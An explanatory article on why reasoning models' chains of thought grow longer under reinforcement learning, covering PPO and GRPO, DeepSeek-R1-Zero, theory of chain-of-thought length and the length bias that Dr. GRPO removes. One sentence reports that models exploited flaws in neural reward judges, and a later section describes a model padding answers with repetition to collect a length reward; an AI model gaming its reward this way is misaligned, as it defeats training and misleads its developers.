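# Why reasoning models' chains of thought grow longer under reinforcement learning, and when the extra length is wasted

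## How reasoning models are trained, and what response length measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers usually train one with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Attempts tend to get longer during training, often growing from hundreds of words to thousands. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of the extra text is useful.

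### Tokens and chains of thought

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Given the question and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a special end marker or the response reaches its token limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this process in reinforcement learning terms in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, meaning the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Because the draws are random, the same model gives different responses to the same question, and training depends on that variety.

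The chain of thought is the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Response length is the number of tokens in the whole response, including the chain of thought, which can make up most of it. In a sample record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Raschka (2026) cautions in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" refers to intermediate text that works through a task step by step, and does not imply that the model reasons as people do.

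### Rewards from checked answers

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in detail. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned only to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. For mathematics problems, it used a verifiable reward, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use neural networks to judge reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit the flaws in such judges during large training runs.

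The model's only other reward was for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. As Raschka stresses, the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning text. It does not depend on length either, so a bonus for longer responses cannot explain why they grow. A chain of thought of 300 tokens and one of 30,000 both earn a reward of 1 if they end in the right answer.

At each training step, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. It ran 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million responses in total. It capped each response at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterward. A response that hits the cap stops there, usually with no final answer to check, and so scores 0.

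### From a score to a better model

The policy gradient turns scores into changes in the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form, which for a language model comes to this:

$$g=\mathbb E\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to the token $o_t$ after the question $q$ and the tokens $o_{<t}$ written so far. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely in that position. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over the sampled tokens. Training therefore pushes the weights toward writing each sampled token again if the outcome was better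 than expected, and away from it if the outcome was worse. If raw rewards of 1 and 0 replaced the advantage, a wrong response would produce no push at all.

This formula is safe for one small step. After that the weights have moved, the sampled responses come from a policy that no longer exists, and further steps on the same samples often lead, Schulman and colleagues found, to destructively large updates. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), tracks for each token the ratio of its probability now to its probability at sampling time:

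$$\rho_t=\frac{p_t^{\text{now}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{now}}$ is the token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the old policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the one that produced the response. The ratio starts at 1. For a question $q$ and a response $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, Liu and colleagues write the quantity that PPO maximizes as

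$$\mathcal J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token had probability 0.50, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.60 when the token's advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 when it is negative. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

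PPO usually gets its advantages from a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward to come from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that in a long chain of thought the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response. However, in DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than the method without a value function at a common default setting, but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

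The replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same question and lets their average score stand in for the expected one:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\left\{\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]\right\}\right]$$

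$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathbb E$ is the average over training questions $q$ and over the responses that the old policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ gives to them.
- $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for the $t$-th token of response $i$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range as before.
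- $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage, the same for every token in it.
- $\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the same model, and $\beta$ sets how much that drift counts against it.

Training code usually minimizes a loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed. Loss aggregation is the rule for combining the terms of all tokens in all responses into one number. PPO, as written above, sums the terms over a response's tokens. GRPO divides that sum by $|o_i|$, so that each response enters as an average over its tokens, and then averages across the group. The division is called length normalization, and some researchers attribute part of the growth in length to it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different formula for GRPO, with one ratio for the whole response and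 no division by length, so two papers from the same company define GRPO differently.

The drift term can also affect response length. PPO for language models commonly subtracts a drift penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response collects more penalties. DeepSeek suggests that this may unintentionally limit response length, whereas GRPO puts the term directly in the objective. Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that developers often leave the term out when they train reasoning models, because these models may need to move far from where they began. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because a rule that checks answers, unlike a learned judge, stays accurate however far the policy drifts.

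### Four responses to one question

Suppose a model answers one question four times.

| Response | Tokens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1,000 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from that mean, so the squared deviations are all 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. The advantage of a correct response is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and that of a wrong one is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four gets about 0.58, and advantages of +0.87 and −0.87. The signs do not change.)

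These advantages don't depend on a response's length or on the quality of any particular step. All 500 tokens of A get +1, including any false start that A recovered from, and all 4,000 tokens of D get −1, including any correct algebra. Training can separate the habits that help from those that merely occur alongside right answers only over many samples.

If all four responses had been correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The reward signal in GRPO therefore comes only from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

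A length cap alone can change which responses training reinforces. With a cap of 800 tokens, B would stop before reaching its answer and score 0. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. A's advantage rises to +1.73, while the other three get −0.58. Training now discourages B's correct reasoning because it exceeded the cap. Caps have grown from the 1,024 tokens that Shao and colleagues used in 2024, which B would only just have met, to 64 times that by the end of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

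### Reading the numbers

Most papers on this subject plot average response length against training steps. In the example, the four responses average 1,625 tokens, but the correct ones average 750 and the wrong ones 2,500. If D alone doubled to 8,000 tokens, the overall average would rise to 2,625 with no change in how the model reaches right answers. A cap of 2,000 tokens would lower the original average to 1,125. Average length can rise because correct responses get longer, wrong responses get longer, questions get harder or the cap is raised, and the cause can't be identified from the average alone.

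Accuracy measured from one response per question is noisy. DeepSeek samples between 4 and 64 responses to each question and reports the share that are correct, which researchers call pass@1. For the four responses above, pass@1 is 50%. Always choosing the most probable next token, instead of sampling, made long responses more repetitive and made scores vary widely between saved versions of a model.

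Another measure uses the majority answer, the one the model gives most often across many responses to the same question. Say A and B both answer 12, C answers 10 and D answers 15. If 12 is correct, the question counts as solved although half the responses were wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% by average accuracy and 86.7% by majority answer on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. Taking the majority of four responses uses 6,500 tokens in the example, while a single response uses 1,625 on average, so any claim that longer reasoning improves accuracy should also be tested against many short attempts.

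### What the tokens cost

OpenAI does not show users the raw reasoning of its models, but it bills the reasoning tokens as output. According to its guide, a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. On OpenAI's *Pricing* list of September 2026, output tokens for its GPT-5 and GPT-6 text models cost five to eight times as much as input tokens. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that rate, response A costs 2 cents and response D costs 16, a small expense for one question that adds up for a business sending millions. OpenAI now advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

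Longer responses also take more time and electricity. The model generates tokens one at a time, so at a given speed a response with twice the tokens takes about twice as long. Each token also requires another pass through the network, which uses more electricity. Users can set their own cap on tokens, but OpenAI warns that if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, they pay for the tokens and may receive no visible answer. The company advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together, which would cost $1 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price if the model used them all.

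The developer pays for long responses during training. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 specialized chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The chips had to generate each of the 5.3 million responses before the model could learn from it, so every increase in average length made the remaining steps slower and more expensive.

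### Too much, too little, and why length grows

Overthinking is reasoning beyond what the answer needs. It may only waste tokens, as when a model checks a correct answer five times, or it may do harm, as when the fifth check leads the model to replace that answer with a wrong one. Underthinking is abandoning a promising line of reasoning before it is worked out. Despite their names, both can occur in long responses. In Response D, the model might have found the right answer at token 600 and then switched to a wrong one, or it might have started on eight good ideas and finished none. Either is consistent with 4,000 tokens and a score of 0, so you have to read the text to tell which happened.

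Researchers have proposed three explanations for why chains of thought grow. *DeepSeek-R1* presents longer reasoning as the skill the model learns, because training rewards right answers and the model gets more of them by exploring alternatives and checking its work. Liu and colleagues attribute at least part of the growth to how the training loss weights long and short responses, especially wrong ones. The third explanation is that models develop a habit of reasoning at length because it helps on hard problems, then do the same on easy ones, where the extra length is wasted.

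## First view: longer reasoning is how the model gets better

On this view, responses get longer because the model gets more answers right when it reasons longer. The main evidence is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. As training went on, the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried second methods, though nobody had taught it to do either. DeepSeek says it simply provided the model "with the right incentives".

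### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The company skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It gave equal weight to the rewards for correctness and format.

Over the run, average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and average response length on the training questions rose steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The largest gains in accuracy came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there. Accuracy on level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. This fits the view well, since hard problems have more steps where the model can make mistakes and benefit more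 from checking.

The wording of the responses changed too. Three experts drew up a list of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Researchers have since argued about the "aha moment" in one response from partway through training. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model breaks off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and goes back to the beginning.

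The total for reflective words is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer responses tend to contain more of every word. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to both the base model and the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. Reflective words increased only five- to sevenfold, so the model may have reflected no more often relative to length than it did at the start. This comparison is rough because the two teams measured different samples of responses. Longer responses also don't easily explain the change in "wait", which went from almost no uses to sudden spikes.

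### The jump at step 8,200

Accuracy and average response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length cap to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek attributes the jump to the higher cap. Raising the cap was the closest thing in the run to an experiment on length.

Some of that jump requires no change to the model's weights, since responses cut off at the cap score 0. Suppose 5% of responses had been hitting the old cap. Doubling the cap lets each of them run for up to 32,768 more tokens, which raises the average response length by up to 1,638 tokens. Any that then reach a right answer score 1.

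The jump is good evidence that the old cap was cutting off responses that would have succeeded. It doesn't explain why the model had come to need such long responses, or rule out a policy with shorter responses that could have solved the same problems under the old cap. The spikes in "wait" also fall close to the change, so it is hard to treat them as a separate sign of learning.

### Why extra tokens can add ability

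There is also a mathematical argument for this view. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can build on the one below, so a network with 60 layers can do roughly 60 operations in sequence before it produces a token. That token then goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the next pass can build on it. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), without a chain of thought, the network's depth limits how many serial computations it can do, while $T$ intermediate tokens raise that number to $T$.

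Suppose a model must work out where five cups end up after a long list of shuffles. With a chain of thought, it can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, and each line depends only on the line before and the next shuffle. Without one, it must process the whole list within its layers, and complexity theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough once the list gets long. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, on repeated squaring and on evaluating logic circuits. The networks needed a great many layers or failed without a chain of thought, but with one they succeeded as soon as they had more than a few layers. The extra tokens mattered much less where the work splits into parallel pieces. For example, one layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

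Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on length. Let $n$ be the length of the question and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in that many steps, give or take a constant factor. Then

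$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2+n^2\right)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side means that a transformer can imitate a computer at a rate of one token per step. The right side limits the bargain: $t(n)$ tokens never buy more than a Turing machine could do in roughly the square of that many steps, plus the square of the question's length. Several results follow.

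| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| about $\log n$ | at most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that benefits |
| proportional to $n$ | anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup shuffles |
| proportional to $n^2$ | whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
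| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the ladder has no top rung and no wide gaps:

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n))\subsetneq\mathsf{CoT}\left(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\right)$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$ and any reasonable $r(n)$ that is at least $n$. Some problems that defeat every transformer limited to a fixed multiple of $n$ tokens become solvable with $n^{1.01}$. The proof starts from a much cruder fact. Computers can solve strictly more problems with more time, and transformers and computers can imitate each other, so $t(n)^9$ tokens must solve more than $t(n)$. Now suppose a small increase in tokens added nothing. By attaching blank symbols to the question, which makes it longer without making it harder, Le and colleagues show that the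 next small increase would add nothing either. Repeating the step would eventually contradict the crude fact.

Some problems also require a minimum number of reasoning steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified form of attention, that multiplying numbers or finding a median takes a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input.

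These theorems strongly support the claim that some problems require long reasoning, but only weakly support the claim that a given model's long reasoning is doing the required work. They prove that suitable weights exist, under idealized assumptions about attention and numerical precision, but not that training finds them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) narrows that gap for one problem, determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even, by deriving a much better guarantee of learning when the model writes intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the usual proofs have the transformer simulate a machine and use its tokens to keep track of the machine's state and memory. Nothing in that construction corresponds to checking a finished answer for the fifth time. A theorem about growth with $n$ also can't be used to work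 out how many tokens one AIME problem needs.

### OpenAI's o1 and the replications

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the model o1 in 2024, reported that accuracy improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. These results made it seem that developers could keep improving models by having them reason longer. But o1 is now several generations old, and OpenAI promotes its newest models partly for needing fewer tokens. The two findings are compatible, because one model can improve by thinking longer while its successor performs better with less thinking.

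Outside groups soon repeated DeepSeek's experiment at smaller scale. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models at four sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used PPO with no drift penalty and rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for format. Reward and response length rose at every size. The largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own run from the same base model, and took a tenth as many training steps. Around step 680 of one run, reward, average response length and the length of correct responses containing reflective words all began to rise faster. The team read responses from before and after that point and found more reflection in the later ones.

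Hu and colleagues also report a comparison that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which slightly reduces the reward credited to a token for every token that follows it. With a factor of 0.999, a correct answer worth 1 gives a credit of 0.74 to a token 300 places before the end and 0.05 to one 3,000 places before it. That puts long responses at a disadvantage. Factors below 1 shortened responses, and the models then struggled to improve. This is what the first view predicts, but discounting also weakens the credit that early steps receive, and that alone might explain why the models struggled.

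Some of their results fit this view less well. The 32-billion-parameter model's average response length rose and fell while its reward kept increasing. The smallest model's responses also grew longer during training, but it scored only 1.0% on AIME 2024 at the end.

DeepScaleR is the replication in which the cap on response length matters most. Luo, Tan and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long responses, so this run can't show that reinforcement learning produces long reasoning on its own. Further reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, ahead of the 40.0% of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The team raised the cap twice, at steps 1,040 and 1,520. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model page from the same project, accuracy reached 33% with a cap of about 8,000 tokens,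 38% with 16,000 and 43% with 24,000. About 4 points of the gain therefore came before the team first raised the cap. The other 10 can't all be credited to longer responses, because each later stage added training as well as a higher cap.

### Where length stalls or runs away

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied when long reasoning appears, and several of their runs didn't follow DeepSeek's pattern.

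Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specializes in mathematics. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, but the model did not use "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively" noticeably more often. Its responses shrank, then grew again, but never became longer than the base model's. While they grew, the model was also drifting back toward the base model, so the team suspects that the penalty for moving away from the base model was pulling responses back to their old length. Their explanation is that the model was too small to quickly develop habits such as rechecking its work, or had seen too many short solutions before reinforcement learning began. If either is right, the first view could still hold for larger models. The run still shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning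 without lengthening it.

In other runs, responses grew too long. The team first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate long responses from another reasoning model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. More and more of them never finished, and at times training accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of unfinished responses leveled off below 100%, which suggests that the limit had begun to curb their growth. But if responses grew only because length earned reward, they should have stopped growing well before that. With the same number of training samples, a limit of 8,000 tokens also gave better results than 16,000, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that a model may need more training before it can benefit from a higher limit.

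The best evidence offered for the first view comes from training models to imitate written solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored above 70% on the MATH problems after imitating long solutions and was still improving, but it leveled off below 55% after imitating short ones. Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 points to the model trained on long solutions and almost nothing to the other. But the long and short solutions came from different teacher models, so they may have differed in quality as well as length.

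### "Aha" passages before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues object that the "aha moment" was present before reinforcement learning. Others had already noticed reflective phrases in the Qwen base models that most replications use. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained, and found plenty of reflection there too. While answering a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Yeo and colleagues suggest that such phrases come from online discussions. They searched a large collection of mathematical web pages, of a kind used to train base models, and found many similar passages in forums, where people propose methods, spot mistakes and start over.

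The best reply is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior the model already produces sometimes, because a response that is never sampled never earns a reward. The first view requires that training make reflection more common where it helps, and Liu and colleagues do find more reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in the base model. The reflection already present in the base model does undercut DeepSeek's description of the behavior as something that emerged during training. Yeo and colleagues' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills from earlier training seems to fit the evidence better.

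Liu and colleagues then tested whether responses with reflection are more accurate. They took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate, which is about what you would expect if reflection made no difference.

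Responses with and without reflection could score the same even if reflection helped, because a model is more likely to write "wait" when its work has gone wrong. Suppose a response in trouble succeeds 20% of the time without reflection and 60% with it, while a response that runs smoothly succeeds 60% of the time and never stops to reflect. The two groups would then score the same, even though reflection had tripled the troubled responses' chance of success. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that reflection may also help the model explore during training, even if it adds little afterward. The objection therefore isn't decisive, but to show that reflection helped, someone has to add or remove it and measure what happens to the answers.

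### Paying for length

Rewarding length directly made one model's responses much longer but hardly changed its accuracy. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about images and had already learned to follow instructions. They added a reward of 0.001 per token to the usual rewards for correctness and format. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model listed one relation after another (not above, not below, not in front) and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

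GRPO magnifies even a reward of a thousandth of a point per token. Take two correct responses of 100 and 200 tokens, with rewards of 1.1 and 1.2 before the format bonus. Subtracting the mean of 1.15 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives the shorter response an advantage of −1 and the longer one +1. Without the length reward, both advantages would have been zero. Whenever the responses in a group were all correct or all wrong, training rewarded only length.

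Defenders of the first view can answer that this experiment rewarded length, while DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and responses grew longer as a side effect. Zhou and colleagues' own main run supports them. It started from the base version of the same model, with no reward for length. Responses first shortened, as the model stopped producing web-page code, and then length and accuracy rose together. Accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial questions about images, went from 31% to 59%, and the model began to write things like "But wait! I can think of something else."

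The reply is weaker because the model with longer reasoning did not score higher. When the team trained the instruction-following version with the ordinary rewards, its reasoning shrank to a generic sentence about measuring distances, followed by an answer, and it scored 66%. The comparison isn't fair, because this version started from a higher base of 56%. Still, questions about which object is nearer the camera may not need many sequential steps, and if so, there is no theoretical reason to expect extra tokens to help.

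The GRPO formula that Zhou and colleagues used divides each response's loss by its length, and Liu and colleagues found the same division in the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Responses in either run could therefore have grown longer partly because of the loss itself.

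## Second view: the training loss favors long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth to a flaw in the training loss. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, and they argue that this penalizes long wrong answers too little. Responses can then keep growing even when the extra length doesn't improve accuracy.

### How GRPO weights each token

In the earlier example of four responses to one question, the two correct responses each have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones each have an advantage of −1. GRPO divides each response's advantage equally among its tokens.

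| Response | Tokens | Final answer | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | correct | +1/500 = +0.002 |
| B | 1,000 | correct | +1/1,000 = +0.001 |
| C | 1,000 | wrong | −1/1,000 = −0.001 |
| D | 4,000 | wrong | −1/4,000 = −0.00025 |

GRPO also divides every weight by four, the size of the group, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Training encourages each token of A twice as strongly as each token of B, and discourages each token of D a quarter as strongly as each token of C. It therefore favors shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

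D has four times as many tokens as C, so both receive the same total penalty, but the difference per token matters where the two responses diverge. Suppose C and D are identical for 990 tokens. Then C starts to write up its answer, while D continues with "Wait" and runs for another 3,000 tokens. Both fail, so a fair update would not favor either choice. GRPO penalizes C's choice four times as heavily, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, "Wait" becomes more likely.

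The same comparison works when each choice sometimes succeeds. Let $a_s$ be the chance of a right answer if the model stops soon and $a_c$ the chance if it continues, with total lengths $T_s$ and $T_c$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the question, treated as fixed. The average push toward stopping is then proportional to

$$\frac{a_s-\mu}{\sigma\,T_s}-\frac{a_c-\mu}{\sigma\,T_c}$$

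A negative value favors continuing. With $\mu=\sigma=0.5$ and lengths of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, four cases come out like this:

| Right if it stops | Right if it continues | GRPO's push | Push without the division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | toward continuing | none |
| 50% | 50% | none | none |
| 100% | 100% | toward stopping | none |
| 20% | 10% | toward continuing | toward stopping |

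The last case is the worst. Stopping succeeds twice as often, yet GRPO still teaches the model to continue.

When the model's chance of success at that point matches its average on the question, the pull toward brevity in right answers cancels the pull toward length in wrong ones. Similarly, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong responses contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the bias has no large effect there. The bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response.

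### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues also object to the other division in GRPO, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that makes its effect easy to see. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct,

$$\hat A=\begin{cases}+\sqrt{(G-k)/k} & \text{for a correct response}\\[2pt]-\sqrt{k/(G-k)} & \text{for a wrong response}\end{cases}$$

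With DeepSeek's groups of 16 answers, a question that the model gets right half the time produces advantages of +1 and −1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these would be +0.5 and −0.5, so the division doubles the question's weight. A question that the model gets right only once produces +3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure, instead of +0.94 and −0.06, so its weight roughly quadruples.

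A question with 15 right answers out of 16 gets the same boost. This bias favors questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, regardless of response length, so it has no obvious effect on length by itself.

### Removing both divisions

Neither division appears if you derive the update from the goal of maximizing the expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the gradient of the expected reward is

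$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\left[(r-B)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $B$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make the estimate less noisy. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled token leaves the average unchanged, because a constant push on every possible token cancels out:

$$\sum_{o_t}\pi_\theta(o_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{o_t}\pi_\theta(o_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

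Liu and colleagues take the group's mean reward as the baseline and keep PPO's clipping. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

$$\mathcal J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\right)\right]$$

$$\tilde A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it isn't quite independent of the response, but this affects only the size of the step. In the example question, the other three responses have a mean reward of 1/3, and using that as the baseline would give A an advantage of 2/3. Dr. GRPO gives it 1/2, or three quarters as much, and the same factor applies to every response in the group.

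In code, the fix is to divide by a constant, such as the length cap, instead of by the response's own length. Every token of A and B then has a weight of +0.5 divided by that constant, and every token of C and D has a weight of −0.5 divided by it. In magnitude, the total weight of D's 4,000 tokens is now eight times that of A's 500, so this weighting may not be neutral in every sense.

### Training with and without the divisions

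Liu and colleagues tested the change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions with each loss. Under both losses, responses at first grew longer as reward rose, much as they did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, so the bias can't account for all the growth. But when the gains in reward slowed, only GRPO's responses kept getting longer. On five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate.

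This is good evidence that the loss can lengthen responses. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the argument about weights makes that division the more likely cause.

The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematical text. With GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which people usually interpret as long reasoning emerging. Dr. GRPO curbed much of the growth in length. This result makes the replications in general harder to interpret, because a chart of accuracy and length rising together looks the same whether or not the length helps.

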